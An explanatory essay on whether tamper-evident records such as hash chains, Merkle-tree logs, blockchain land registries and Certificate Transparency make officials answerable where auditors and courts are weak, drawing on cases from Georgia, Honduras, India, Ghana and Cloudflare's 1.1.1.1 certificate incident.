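# Do tamper-proof records help when nobody is placed to read them?

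## What is a tamper-proof record, and what does accountability require?

A tamper-proof record is one that nobody can alter without leaving a trace that others can detect. Engineers often say "tamper-evident" instead, because nothing stops someone from trying to alter the record. Over the past decade or so, governments have tried such records for land titles, in several cases with blockchains, the kind of shared ledger that underlies Bitcoin. They have also moved public contracts and identity data into digital systems that outsiders can inspect or that officials cannot quietly edit. The hope was that officials who could not rewrite the files would have to answer for their contents. Some of these governments run weak-oversight states, meaning states whose auditors, courts, legislature or press seldom detect and punish official misconduct. Whether officials in these states will have to answer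 for the records depends partly on the cryptography, which works well, and partly on what people do with the records.

### One altered land title

Suppose a registrar in a district land office takes a bribe from a developer to change the owner's name on a title. In an ordinary database, anyone with administrator rights can overwrite the field in a minute, and can often edit the log of changes too, if the system keeps one. The real owner may find out years later, when a bank refuses her a loan against the land.

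A *hash* would let her check whether the title had changed. It is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing one letter in the file produces a very different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the owner had kept the hash of her title from the day she bought the land, she could run the program on today's title and see that the two hashes do not match. If the office holds the only copy of the original hash, the registrar can replace that too.

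A *hash chain* makes the replacement more laborious. Each entry in the register contains the hash of the entry before it. If the altered title is entry 5,000, its new hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 5,001. The registrar has to correct entry 5,001, which changes that entry's hash and creates a mismatch with entry 5,002, and so on up to the newest entry. A registrar who controls the whole chain can still do this quickly on an ordinary laptop, even if the chain is long.

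The colleagues' *digital signatures* are harder to get round. An officer uses a secret key, which is a very long number, to compute a stamp from the text of an entry. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key stamped exactly this text. If a colleague signed entry 5,001, the registrar cannot rewrite it without that colleague's key. If the registrar signed the altered title, the signature would also identify the registrar's key, but not necessarily the person who used it, because offices share passwords and smart cards.

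A *blockchain* is a hash chain that many computers each hold a copy of, with a rule for agreeing on what to add next. The computers add entries in batches, called blocks. If a registrar rewrites the district office's copy, the other computers will reject the altered version. This protection depends on who runs the other computers. Anybody can join a public blockchain such as Bitcoin's, while an operator picks the members of a permissioned blockchain. If a ministry picks only its own departments, a minister can order all of them to change the history together.

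Registries can get much of the same protection more cheaply by *anchoring*, which means lodging a record's hash with an outside party or on a public blockchain. For example, a registry might send out the latest hash in its chain every night. Since each entry contains the hash of the one before, those 64 characters commit the registry to everything earlier, while the titles stay on its machines. The registrar can still rebuild the whole chain, but the result won't match the hash lodged outside. Only entries made since the last anchoring can be quietly revised, so anchoring once a year gives rather little protection.

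Suppose the district office has all of this and the registrar changes the name anyway. The change breaks the chain, but somebody still has to run the check, notice the break, trace it to entry 5,000, and do something about a registrar who may have friends in the ministry.

### Actor and forum

People use the word accountability for almost any quality they like in a government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) defined it narrowly so that an observer could tell when it was missing. He was responding to a complaint that the European Union suffered from serious accountability deficits. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can question the actor and pass judgment, and the actor may then face consequences.

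In the land office, the registrar is the actor, and the forum might be a court, an internal inspectorate, the national audit office or a parliamentary committee. Because the definition uses "may", a court that hears the registrar out and acquits has still held the registrar to account. An ombudsman who receives a damning file but has no authority to question the registrar has not done so.

In an earlier chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Public Management*, Bovens (2005) allows the forum to be a particular person or agency, the general public in the case of public managers, or even God or one's conscience. On that reading, a government that puts its land register online can fairly claim to have informed a forum. But informing is only the first stage of giving an account. The general public cannot summon a registrar and has no procedure for reaching a verdict, so a narrower body has to take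 over before the rest of the definition can apply.

*Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes a longer list that the political scientist Johan Olsen drew up in 2015. It starts with establishing facts and assigning responsibility, then setting standards and applying them to the conduct and the reasons given, and finally "building and applying capabilities for sanctioning". A tamper-proof record helps establish the facts, but the capabilities for sanctioning take years and a budget to build, and vendors don't supply them with the software.

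Bovens's definition also requires the actor and the forum to be separate parties. Self-certification, in which the body responsible for a system declares on its own evidence that the system meets the rules, makes the actor its own forum. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages or scoring bids, with limited human direction at each step. It can log what it did, but it has no salary or pension to lose, so the people who deployed it have to face any consequences.

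### From event to consequence

Between the developer's payment and any punishment of the registrar lie five steps:

1. Someone enters the event truthfully.
2. The entry survives unaltered. *(Immutability, the resistance of a record to later change, secures this step.)*
3. Someone reads the entry.
4. A forum judges the conduct.
5. Somebody with authority acts on the judgement.

A failure at any step ends the sequence. Hashes don't stop a registrar who cannot edit old entries from accepting a forged deed of sale as genuine, and the chain will then preserve the false entry. Nor do they stop the registrar from leaving out a transaction, which no check on the existing entries can reveal. Even the survival of entries depends partly on a reader, because a broken link deters nobody if nobody recomputes the chain. If a registry anchors its hashes every night but no one has compared the anchors with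 the register in five years, the safety of its records depends in practice largely on its administrators' honesty.

A person is *placed to read* a record if they have access to it, the skill and motive to examine it, and enough power and safety to act on what it shows. The owner of the stolen parcel has the most motive. She may have access, if the registry lets citizens look up their own titles, but she probably needs help to compare two hashes and can do little beyond filing a complaint. A clerk at the next desk has access and skill, and very likely knows already, but lacks safety because the registrar writes the staff appraisals. A reporter from the capital may have skill and motive but no login. The state auditor has access, trained staff and a legal mandate, but may owe the appointment to the minister whose cousin is the developer.

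Nobody in that office has all five. One person doesn't need to have them all, since the clerk can tip off the reporter, whose story can push a prosecutor into opening a case. But each handover can fail, and each puts somebody at risk. Reformers who publish a register and then wait for "the public" to examine it tend to assume that people with access also have the other four.

### A simple model of the registrar's risk

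A registrar who weighs the developer's money against the danger of getting caught can do it in one line:

expected penalty = chance the evidence survives × chance someone reads it × chance of action × penalty

The following figures are invented to show how the terms combine. If the chance of survival is 0.6, of reading 0.02 and of action 0.1, and the penalty is 100,000 in the local currency, the expected penalty is 120. A perfect tamper-proof record, which ensures that the evidence always survives, raises it to 200. Keeping the old registry, with survival still at 0.6, but raising the chances of reading and action to 0.5 each brings it to 15,000. If the developer offers 5,000, a registrar who cares only about money accepts in the first two cases and refuses in the third.

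The difference arises because reading has more room to improve than survival. The same percentage increase in either would have the same effect on the product, but survival starts at 0.6 and can rise by two thirds at most, while reading starts at 0.02 and could rise fiftyfold. An office that loses nine out of ten files would have far more to gain from preservation, and some land offices may well be like that. The value of the technology therefore depends on how evidence currently gets lost, which a government ought to find out before it signs a contract.

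In the model, perfect preservation adds 80 to the expected penalty in the office where reading and action are rare, but 10,000, or 125 times as much, where reading and action each stand at 0.5. Economists call such goods complements, meaning that each is worth more when the other is present. If the model is roughly right, tamper-proof records help most in countries that already have working auditors and courts, which are not the ones whose officials most need restraining.

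An advocate of tamper-proof records could reasonably reply that the chances in the model are not independent. A defence lawyer can no longer suggest that someone doctored the file, so prosecutors may bring cases they would once have dropped, and the chance of action rises along with the chance of survival. That seems plausible, but with the chance of reading fixed at 0.02, the expected penalty cannot exceed 2,000 even if survival and action are both certain, which is still less than the developer's 5,000. To deter this registrar, the record also has to bring in readers or carry a heavier penalty. It might bring in readers by making checks easier, or by lasting long enough for someone to come along later. Officials may also overrate the risk for a while after a new system arrives, which would deter them without any additional readers. We would need evidence to know how strong these effects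 are.

### Where oversight is weak

Governments have no direct reading of the chance that someone will examine a file and act on it. The nearest thing in wide use is an index of institutions, and the World Justice Project's *WJP Rule of Law Index 2025* (2025) covers 143 countries and jurisdictions. It rests on the answers of more than 215,000 ordinary people and on over 4,100 survey responses from legal practitioners and scholars, so it measures perceptions and experiences. Scores run from 0 to 1. Eight countries in which governments or their partners have tried new kinds of public record, for land, contracts or identity, stood as follows:

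| Country | Score, 2025 | Rank of 143 | Change in score since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 0.82 | 10 | +0.2% |
| Georgia | 0.58 | 52 | −2.4% |
| Ghana | 0.54 | 63 | −0.5% |
| India | 0.49 | 86 | −1.7% |
| Albania | 0.49 | 87 | +1.2% |
| Ukraine | 0.48 | 90 | −0.7% |
| Sierra Leone | 0.44 | 109 | +1.4% |
| Honduras | 0.41 | 116 | −1.3% |

At least two of them moved only slightly in the 2026 edition. Albania slipped to 91st with a score of 0.48 (Maska.al, *Shteti i së drejtës, Shqipëria humbet 4 vende në renditjen botërore*, 2026), and Ghana rose one place to 62nd with 0.55 (Camara, *État de droit 2026*, 2026).

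Estonia stands well apart from the other countries, which is a reason for caution about citing its digital state as a model for Honduras. Georgia and Ghana are in the upper half of the world ranking, so "weak oversight" describes them less well than it does the countries at the bottom of the table. However, Georgia's fall was among the twenty steepest of the year.

The overall score is a poor measure for this purpose because it mixes checks on government with things like crime control and delays in the civil courts. The United Arab Emirates ranks 37th even though it does not allow political parties. Several of the index's 44 narrower indicators come closer to measuring the parts of being placed to read. One, for access, measures whether officials grant requests for information in reasonable time and without a bribe. Two, for power, measure whether auditors and ombudsmen are independent enough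 to check the government, and whether the authorities investigate, prosecute and punish officials for misconduct. The auditing indicator fell in 63% of countries in 2025. Another indicator, for safety, measures whether journalists, civil society groups, parties and individuals can comment on policy without fear of retaliation. The index has no indicator for a reader's skill or motive.

A government can open its records while its citizens lose the means to act on them. Digitisation has made public records in Africa easier to obtain over the past decade, according to the Mo Ibrahim Foundation's *2026 Ibrahim Index of African Governance* (2026), yet the continent's overall score for accountability and transparency declined marginally between 2016 and 2025. The foundation traces most of that decline to countries that had coups, so the figures do not show that digitisation failed.

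## What can a tamper-proof record prove?

To check one title in a hash chain, an owner has to recompute every link between her entry and the newest one. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reports that in a log of 80 million events, proving that one event is present can take 800 megabytes of data. Crosby and Wallach's own design did it in 3 kilobytes with a *Merkle tree*, a tree of hashes. An owner might run a check that small on her phone, but hardly anyone will run the larger one.

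With a Merkle tree, a stranger can verify that a particular entry is in the log and that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. Neither check shows whether the entry is true.

### A register of four deeds

Suppose a land registry holds four deeds, D1 to D4. Its computer hashes each deed to get h1 to h4. It joins h1 and h2 end to end and hashes the result to get h12, then does the same with h3 and h4 to get h34, and with h12 and h34 to get the *root*, R4.

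```
            R4
          /    \
       h12      h34
       /  \     /  \
     h1    h2  h3   h4
     |     |   |    |
     D1    D2  D3   D4
```

Changing one letter of D2 changes h2, which changes h12, which changes the root. If the registry signs the root every night and hands it out, those 64 characters commit it to the exact text of all four deeds. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a specification for public logs of website certificates, defines the tree in the same way, except that it puts one marker in front of a single entry and a different one in front of a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass one off as the other.

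The owner of D3 wants to know that her deed is in the register. She has her own copy of the deed and tonight's root. The registry sends her h4 and h12, and her computer does the rest:

1. It hashes her copy of D3, which gives h3.
2. It joins h3 to h4 and hashes them, which gives h34.
3. It joins h12 to h34, hashes them, and compares the result with R4.

If the two match, her deed is in the register that R4 summarises. This is an *inclusion proof*. She did not have to see the other three deeds. Nor did she have to trust the clerk who sent the hashes, because nobody knows how to invent hashes that would lead from a different deed to the same root. The saving is trivial with four deeds, but with a million she needs only 20 hashes, or about 1,300 characters.

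Now suppose D4 arrived only today. Yesterday's register had three deeds, and because D3 had no partner, the root R3 was the hash of h12 and h3. The owner kept R3. The registry sends her h12, h3 and h4. From h12 and h3 she recomputes yesterday's root and compares it with the one she kept. From h3 and h4 she gets h34, and from h12 and h34 she gets today's root. If both match, the first three deeds have not changed since yesterday, because the same h12 and h3 went into both calculations. This is a *consistency proof*. If the registrar had changed the name on D2 overnight, no value of h12 would fit both roots.

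The consistency proof works only because the owner kept R3. An owner without yesterday's root can still confirm that her deed is in tonight's tree, but she can't tell whether the registrar built that tree an hour ago.

### Who does the checking

Crosby and Wallach made this dependence part of their definition. Their model has clients who submit events, an untrusted logger, and auditors who demand proofs from the logger. "Tamper-evidence requires auditing", they wrote. A logger who knows that nobody will audit a new event or a new root can tamper with it undetected, and in that case the log is by definition not tamper-evident. On this view, a software company can supply a registry with a log that is easy to audit, but the log is tamper-evident only if somebody audits it.

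The model has demanding assumptions. Clients must pass each root they receive to the auditors immediately, some auditor must examine every root, and at least one auditor must be incorruptible. A weak-oversight state is more or less a place where the last assumption is in doubt. But the argument depends on what the logger knows. A registrar who cannot tell which titles somebody will check takes some risk by altering any of them, so a few unpredictable auditors may be enough to deter tampering.

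Readers also have to compare their roots with each other. Suppose the registrar keeps two trees. In one, D3 names the rightful owner, and in the other it names the developer. The owner receives the root of the first tree and the bank receives the root of the second. Each asks for an inclusion proof and gets a valid one. The next day the registrar adds the same new deeds to both trees, and each reader gets a valid consistency proof. Engineers call this a split view. None of the checks described so far detects it, and Laurie and colleagues concede that it forces users to treat each certificate log as a trusted third party.

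If a registrar shows different readers different versions of the log, two readers with different versions will expose it as soon as they compare roots. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), an explanation for programmers, points out that the registrar must maintain both versions indefinitely, because each deceived reader checks that later logs contain the earlier entries. Sending a reader the wrong version even once would reveal the deception. If the registrar signed both roots, it also cannot deny having issued them.

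Comparing records is hard when the suspect carries the messages between the people comparing them. *Fortress* (2026) describes a server that sends Alice and Bob different versions of a post, then intercepts whatever they write to each other about it. An owner and a bank can telephone each other instead, but each has to know that the other exists and have a reason to call. Anchoring helps because a root in a public place is the same for everyone who looks.

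Certificate logs have signed conflicting versions in practice, apparently by accident. Sleevi (2016), in *Upcoming CT Log Removal*, announced that Chrome would stop accepting Izenpe's certificate log, which had signed two conflicting trees because it used the same key for a test log and the real one. The next year, a cloud outage led Venafi's log to sign inconsistent roots, as Topletz (2017) reported in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs*. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Andrew Ayer, who runs the monitoring company SSLMate, counted 23 certificate log failures since 2016. Four were inconsistent roots, and he traced only one of the 23 to a security compromise. He argues on agwa.name that verifiability matters only if a diverse set of people bother to verify. Volunteers around the world run a small, free SSLMate program that fetches each log's current state and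 sends it to a shared collection point.

### Alteration, false entry and omission

If the registrar rewrites a deed that is already in the tree, anyone who kept an old root can detect the change and prove it. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) calls such proof of a log's misbehaviour irrefutable, and a judge would need only the two signed roots and an explanation of the arithmetic.

If the registrar enters a forged deed of sale as D5, the developer can produce a valid inclusion proof for a sale that never happened. To discover the false entry, somebody has to compare D5 with evidence outside the register, such as the seller's account or the notary's file. Even then, it is arguable whether the registrar did wrong, because they can claim an honest mistake. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* likewise notes that a certificate that should not exist is not conclusive proof of misbehaviour.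 The log does help the seller by recording what the registry accepted and roughly when, so the office cannot erase the forged deed once she complains.

An omission may leave nothing to find. A buyer hands in a genuine deed and pays the fee, but the registrar leaves the deed in a drawer and a month later registers the developer as purchaser of the same land. Every root is still consistent with the one before.

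The buyer's best defence is a receipt, a signed promise from the office to register the deed. If the office has to give her one, she can later demand an inclusion proof, and failure to supply it is evidence against the office. Certificate logs issue promises of this kind. Ayer (2017), in *WoSign log failure to incorporate entry within the MMD*, checked every such promise inside the certificates in public logs and found 18 that the log of the certificate company WoSign had never kept. Ayer could do this because the promises were in copies that WoSign did not control. Each receipt therefore served as the record of a *second writer*, a party outside the control of the one being checked, which keeps its own record of the same events. A buyer without a receipt or a copy of her own has little evidence with which to challenge the register.

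### Public logs for website certificates

The largest test of these ideas is Certificate Transparency. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular key belongs to that address. Companies and agencies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. There are hundreds of top-level authorities, and a browser that trusts one will accept its certificate for almost any site. In 2011 attackers broke into one authority, the Dutch firm DigiNotar, and issued hundreds of certificates with its keys. The hack prompted engineers to build Certificate Transparency's public logs, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025).

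Before issuing a certificate, an authority sends its contents to several logs. Each log returns a signed promise to add the certificate, typically within 24 hours, and the authority puts these promises into the finished certificate. Most major browsers reject a certificate that lacks promises from at least two logs, so an authority can't hide a certificate from the logs and still have those browsers accept it. But they still accept a false certificate if it has been logged. The designers hoped that a site's owner would see an unfamiliar certificate in the log and raise the alarm.

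Owners rarely check the logs themselves. Anyone can run a monitor, but Dahlberg and Pulls (2017), in *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs*, noted that a monitor has to run continuously and needs copies of the logs, so most monitoring had moved to services that do it for customers. The search site crt.sh opened in 2015 and Facebook offered a monitoring tool in 2016, according to the Certificate Transparency project's timeline. Owners who use a service have to trust it.

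In *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, Treitz (2026) tested how much trust remains by using software to search a formal model of the system for attacks. The software found an attack in which a corrupt authority issues a false certificate and a corrupt log hides the entry from the monitor. The ordinary system identifies the guilty authority only if the logs are honest and the monitor knows what the true certificate looks like. The monitor also has to act, and Treitz's model includes one that "sleeps": it receives the false certificate and does nothing.

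For privacy and speed reasons, none of the browsers Treitz examined checks for itself whether a log kept its promise. Chrome comes closest by having some users send a random sample of the certificates they encounter to Google, which looks for them in the logs. If each certificate has a chance *p* of being checked and an attacker uses *n* false ones on these users, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% sample and 100 false certificates, that is about 63%, provided Google checks the logs properly.

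### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a free service at the address 1.1.1.1 that converts website names into the numerical addresses computers use. Millions of devices rely on it. If somebody had a false certificate for 1.1.1.1 and could divert a user's traffic, they might pose as the service and see which sites that user was looking up.

Between February 2024 and August 2025 a Croatian certificate authority, Fina, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Fina had used the address in internal tests. All twelve certificates went into public logs, where anyone could have found them with a search. Nobody raised them publicly until someone posted on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025, more than eighteen months after the first was issued. Cloudflare received a report through its own disclosure programme on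 2 September and another early on 3 September, but its staff misfiled both. Its engineers noticed a message on a public mailing list at 10:59 that morning and declared an incident 69 minutes later. Fina had revoked the last certificate by the next morning.

On paper, it is hard to think of a better-placed reader than Cloudflare. It had access, skill and motive, enough standing to get Microsoft's attention within hours, and nothing to fear from Fina. It operates certificate logs and runs a monitor that warns customers about certificates they didn't ask for. Yet Cloudflare wrote, "We failed three times." Its monitor did not raise alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses. Its filtering was too crude for a company with so many names and certificates, and staff could not keep up by hand. Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not switched them on for all its own domains. The last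 two failures were due to limited attention, which can be a problem even for a capable and willing reader. Rasmus Dahlberg drew a similar lesson in Sigsum's *Follow up from weekly meet*, a message to developers of transparency logs. He wrote that a working monitor is a basic assumption of the whole scheme, and that setting one up is not always easy.

The discovery also depended partly on luck. Most programs that use 1.1.1.1 do not require a certificate to be in any log, so Fina's certificates would have worked just as well with those programs if Fina had not logged them. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. The danger was smaller because Chrome, Apple, Android and Mozilla did not trust Fina by default, though Microsoft did.

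On 3 September, Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, posted details of three still-valid certificates to a Mozilla mailing list. By the end of the next day, other readers had found a certificate for 2.2.2.2, an address that belongs to Oracle, and several more with defects such as spaces in the site's name. The evidence had been intact in the logs, and a handful of people went through it in about a day once they had a reason to.

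Fina's own checks had missed all of these certificates. Perincic, in *Financijska agencija (Fina)*, the agency's account to Mozilla, put the total at 13, including the one for 2.2.2.2, and explained that internal audits sampled customers' certificates but not test certificates. Croatia's supervisory body then asked for an audit by an outside assessor. Under questioning on the same page, Fina disclosed that it did not log certificates for payment services, 33 of which were valid at the time.

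### When the logs did expose misconduct

Defenders of the logs can fairly call the 1.1.1.1 case an odd one to judge them by. Before the logs existed, certificates like Fina's usually went unnoticed for good, and browsers have since dropped several untrustworthy authorities because of the logs, according to agwa.name. The best-known is Symantec, once a major issuer. Outsiders found multiple improper Symantec certificates in the logs, and all the major platforms eventually stopped trusting the company, according to SSLMate's *Timeline of Certificate Authority Failures*.

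In 2017, security researchers searched the logs for certificates with invalid site names and found that several authorities had issued them. One was Camerfirma, which had issued about 15 with names that work only inside a private network. The researchers told the company but got no answer, because such reports went to a single employee. Camerfirma revoked the certificates only after Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had opened a formal incident, according to Mozilla's *CA/Camerfirma Issues*.

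The people who succeeded could search the logs in bulk and knew what a valid certificate looks like. They could spot an invalid name from the certificate alone, without asking the site's owner. Some of them, like Ayer, also earn a living from monitoring. Most importantly, they could take their findings to browser makers, who question certificate authorities in public and can drop one from the list of those they trust, which takes away much of its business. In Bovens's terms, browser makers are a forum, and they don't answer to the authorities they judge.

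A land registry can use the same hash trees and proofs, but a forged deed looks like any other deed, and there is no equivalent of a browser maker to reject deeds that were never logged. Banks might take on part of that role by refusing to lend against a title without an inclusion proof. Registrars would then find it harder to leave a deed out of the log, but a bank would still lend to a developer whose forged deed had been logged.

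## Did blockchain land registries make officials answerable?

Companies that offered blockchains to land registries promised that no official could secretly reassign a title. Bitfury built the best-known of these systems with Georgia's National Agency of Public Registry. On the website for Exonum, its blockchain software, Bitfury claims that owners can prove a title by pointing to a timestamp that not even the agency can alter. If that is right, owners who distrust the registry can still rely on its records.

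A title that a bank trusts can secure a loan. The Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto, whom Bitfury names as a partner in the Georgian project, argues that land without such a title is "dead capital". *Blockchain for smart sustainable cities*, a United Nations report by U4SSC, makes the same argument. *Blockchain and Property in 2018* (Graglia and Mellon, 2018) reports that de Soto had joined Patrick Byrne, the founder of the American online retailer Overstock, in a company that would put titles from developing countries on a blockchain for use as collateral.

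Graglia and Mellon also give reasons for poorer countries to go first. Corruption gives these countries a stronger motive than a country like Sweden has, and those with few old records can start afresh cheaply. Records copied in many places would survive a disaster like Haiti's 2010 earthquake, which destroyed an unknown number of deeds. Both worked for New America, a Washington think tank that had founded an initiative with Bitfury to promote blockchains in government, and they disclose this connection.

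### What Georgia anchored to Bitcoin

The agency and Bitfury signed their first agreement in April 2016. *Integration of Blockchain Technology into a Land Registration System for Immutable Traceability* (2019), a case study for which researchers interviewed eight people, including agency and Bitfury staff, sets out how a sale then went through:

1. The buyer and seller visit an office, where an agent checks their identities and takes a joint application.
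2. The agency's software produces a PDF extract of the title, signs it with a key that only the agency holds, and adds a third party's timestamp.
3. The signed file goes into permanent storage on the agency's own server.
4. A program hashes the newly signed files, joins the hashes in a Merkle tree, and writes the root into a Bitcoin transaction.
5. The agency publishes the transaction on its website.

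An owner who keeps her PDF and has the neighbouring hashes can compute the root of the hash tree and look for it on the Bitcoin blockchain, which no ministry can alter. If the root is there, the agency issued exactly this document by the date the root was recorded.

The owner can't learn from this whether the agency has since issued another extract for the same parcel. In the design the researchers describe, the program builds a tree from the new files only, with nothing like a consistency proof to link today's register to yesterday's. If a corrupt registrar puts the parcel in a developer's name, the program will anchor the developer's extract in the same way. The owner could still show a court that she once held the title, but her signed and timestamped PDF would have given her most of that evidence without Bitcoin. The anchor mainly protects her against an agency that colludes with the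 timestamping firm.

One interviewee conceded that, in theory, somebody could amend the data before it reached the blockchain. The blockchain also gives only limited protection against disasters because, according to U4SSC, the full ownership details stay in the agency's database. A hash can confirm that a surviving copy of a deed is genuine, but nobody can rebuild a lost deed from it, so the agency needs ordinary backups.

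### Which reform cut the bribes

An analysis for the World Economic Forum suggested that other countries could copy Georgia's blockchain registry, according to U4's *Anti-corruption reforms have been successful in Georgia* (2022). U4, a Norwegian centre that advises aid donors on corruption, thinks the blockchain has been given credit that belongs to earlier reforms.

Those reforms began after the Rose Revolution of late 2003 brought in a new government. A 2004 law abolished the old state registries. The reformed agency funded itself from its own fees, digitised the ownership register and its paper maps, and simplified registration, while other institutions took over tasks such as selling state property. People had been paying bribes for faster processing, among other things, and the agency now offered it for an official fee, so the money went to the agency instead of to clerks.

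In a 2004 national survey in Georgia, 97% of respondents considered the Civil Registry the country's most corrupt agency. Two years later, 97% thought it free of corruption. These figures measure perceptions rather than bribes, and they are not about land, since the Civil Registry issues birth certificates and passports. But it was reformed in a similar way at the same time as the land registry, and the change in opinion came ten years before Bitfury hashed its first Georgian land title.

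By the time of the pilot, the World Bank ranked Georgia third in the world for registering property, with one procedure that took a day and cost the owner nothing. *New America's Tbilisi agreement heralds significant expansion of blockchain to manage property registries* (2017) cites these figures as a reason to expect success there. It also quotes a World Bank estimate that only 15 to 20% of Georgian land titles were registered, so for most landholders, getting an entry at all was the more urgent problem.

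If a registry already keeps its records well, a tamper-proof layer can add little to the chance that evidence survives. Comparing a blockchain with other solutions before the pilot could have shown whether it added anything, but Lazuashvili's master's thesis, on which the 2019 case study was based, found that nobody had done so. According to U4's summary of the thesis, the pilot happened largely because Bitfury was already in the country and encouraged the government to try its technology. Everyone the researchers interviewed called the project a success, yet the researchers found no metrics by which anyone had judged it. They described it as an "add-on", paid for by Bitfury, that made registration more expensive to run.

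As of 2022, U4 knew of no case of tampering, and Bitfury's account of the project mentions no official whom the anchors exposed. Effective deterrence could explain the lack of cases, but the registry had a good reputation both before and after 2016, so the lack of cases doesn't show what the blockchain contributed. Georgia's score on Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index rose strongly after 2004 and flattened after 2016. This is weak evidence against the blockchain, because the index covers the whole state.

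Almost anyone with an extract could, in principle, have checked it. Eurasianet reported about 100,000 titles in the system during its early rollout, and DevelopmentAid's *Blockchain technology simplifies land registration in Georgia* gives around one million registered processes. To judge whether the system had readers, we would need to know how many owners or banks ever checked an entry, but both figures count only what the registry put in.

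The Georgian government has since looked for another blockchain. *Harnessing Blockchain to Facilitate Digital Transformation*, by two lawyers at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (Ahma and Al-Saleh, 2021), still described "early experiments" in which the data was held centrally and only hashes were stored on a blockchain. On 1 December 2025, Rahimova (2025), in *Georgia signs MoU with Hedera to explore blockchain use in public registry*, reported that the Ministry of Justice had signed a memorandum with Hedera, a blockchain platform, which might lead to moving the registry's data there. A week later, the National Agency of Public Registry's *A new concept for transferring data to the blockchain network* (2025) announced a joint working group and did not mention Bitfury. Sikder (2025), in *Georgia Advances Land Registry and Real Estate Tokenization Following Dubai*, wrote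 that Georgia "previously used" Bitcoin for the registry.

It is unclear from these reports whether the agency still anchors any titles to Bitcoin. The agency still has the digital register that the earlier reforms produced, and can evidently run it without knowing which blockchain it will use next.

### Honduras and the officials' veto

Honduras had a much greater need for records that officials could not alter. According to Graglia and Mellon, roughly $100 million had gone into digital land records there, and the systems had proved vulnerable to title fraud. By 2015 the data was obsolete because it had not been maintained, and the Property Institute, the agency in charge, had gone back to paper.

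Epigraph, a start-up that Matt Regan founded in December 2014, planned a new registry with Factom, a Texas blockchain company. In January 2015 Regan and Factom's president travelled to Honduras at their own expense and pitched it to the government's chief of staff, who also headed the Property Institute. They went home without a formal agreement. In May, Reuters nevertheless reported that Honduras would build a title registry with Bitcoin technology.

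Meanwhile, corrupt officials had allegedly stolen some $350 million from the social security institute, and during the resulting scandal the government paid the proposal little attention. It signed a letter of intent only in 2016. The pilot never got beyond organisational questions, such as whether to run the new registry beside the old one. Honduran contacts rarely answered emails or joined scheduled calls, and Epigraph often dealt with minor officials who could not make decisions. Then the government turned to its re-election campaign, and the companies moved on to other work.

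Regan suspects that officials feared for their jobs or power, though he also mentions the failure of earlier systems and the uncertainty around the election. Some people at the World Bank distrusted the companies because they had bypassed the usual bidding. With hindsight, Regan would have kept staff in Honduras to win over individual officials and looked for an investor to show that the companies were serious.

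The first of those regrets points to a difficulty for the promoters' case. A registry's officials have to install the system that is supposed to restrain them, enter its data and maintain it, and they can stop the project by not answering emails. New America observed in 2017 that immutability "would be rejected by an actively corrupt system". Graglia and Mellon could only hope that the prospect of economic growth would outweigh the resistance. They also quote a Ukrainian official who thought the reformers there were safe for the time being, because few of their colleagues understood the project well enough to feel threatened. That protection is unlikely to last once a record embarrasses someone.

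Since Epigraph never ran its registry, there was nothing for anybody to read, and it exposed no official. None of it is in use.

### Pilots and working registers

Many other projects were at an early stage when the Oakland Institute counted them in *Land Unchained?*, a critical survey that grew out of a 2020 report. Of the 28 countries in its table, 17 were still planning, five were testing a pilot, and two, Honduras and Brazil, had abandoned their projects. Only four had a large-scale project in progress: Georgia, India, Zambia and the United States (in Wyoming).

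Even a working pilot may not make officials answerable. Graglia and Mellon found that companies had set up a parallel registry in almost every case they studied, which left legal title in the official one. In October 2017 the company Propy arranged the sale of a property in Kyiv to an American technology journalist for $60,000 in cryptocurrency. The parties also registered the transfer on paper, because only the paper registry had legal force. A registrar who wanted to cheat the new owner would have altered the paper registry, and Propy's copy would have helped only if someone compared the two.

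Later articles can easily blur the distinction between testing a registry and showing that it works. Ahma and Al-Saleh cite Sweden as an example of a blockchain land registry that ensures "complete trust in government data", but their source calls the Swedish project a testbed. Graglia and Mellon describe it as a consortium's attempt to evaluate the technology, and the Oakland Institute still listed it as a pilot in 2020. The 2019 case study of Georgia calls the country a pioneer in the "successful application" of blockchain, then reports that it could find no metrics. Counting the successes reported in this literature would probably overstate how many there were.

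The Indian state of Andhra Pradesh is also cited as an example of a blockchain registry. Ownership disputes often lead to conflict there, and the records sit in central government databases that someone could alter without authority. The state asked ChromaWay, a Swedish software company, for a system to replace the registry's technology. When Graglia and Mellon wrote, the system was a proof of concept that had not entered a first phase of development.

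Graglia and Mellon describe the government as still the source of the data, with ChromaWay supplying only the system for storing it. U4 reports that the registry struggled to ensure that the information entered on the blockchain was correct. An official who could once have edited a title would now have to enter a false one, which is a little harder to do unnoticed because the entry stays on the record. Neither Graglia and Mellon nor U4 mentions any way for landholders to check their entries, or any official whom the records exposed. The large Indian project in the Oakland Institute's table involved two other companies, so it doesn't show what became of ChromaWay's project.

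### Land that belongs to several people in Ghana

In Ghana, two companies, Bitland and BenBen, set out to put land titles on a blockchain. The Oakland Institute listed both as still planning in 2020, with a start date of 2017. *Beyond the Hype*, a master's thesis, attributes the delay to Ghana's lack of the digital records and aerial mapping that such a registry needs before it can store accurate information.

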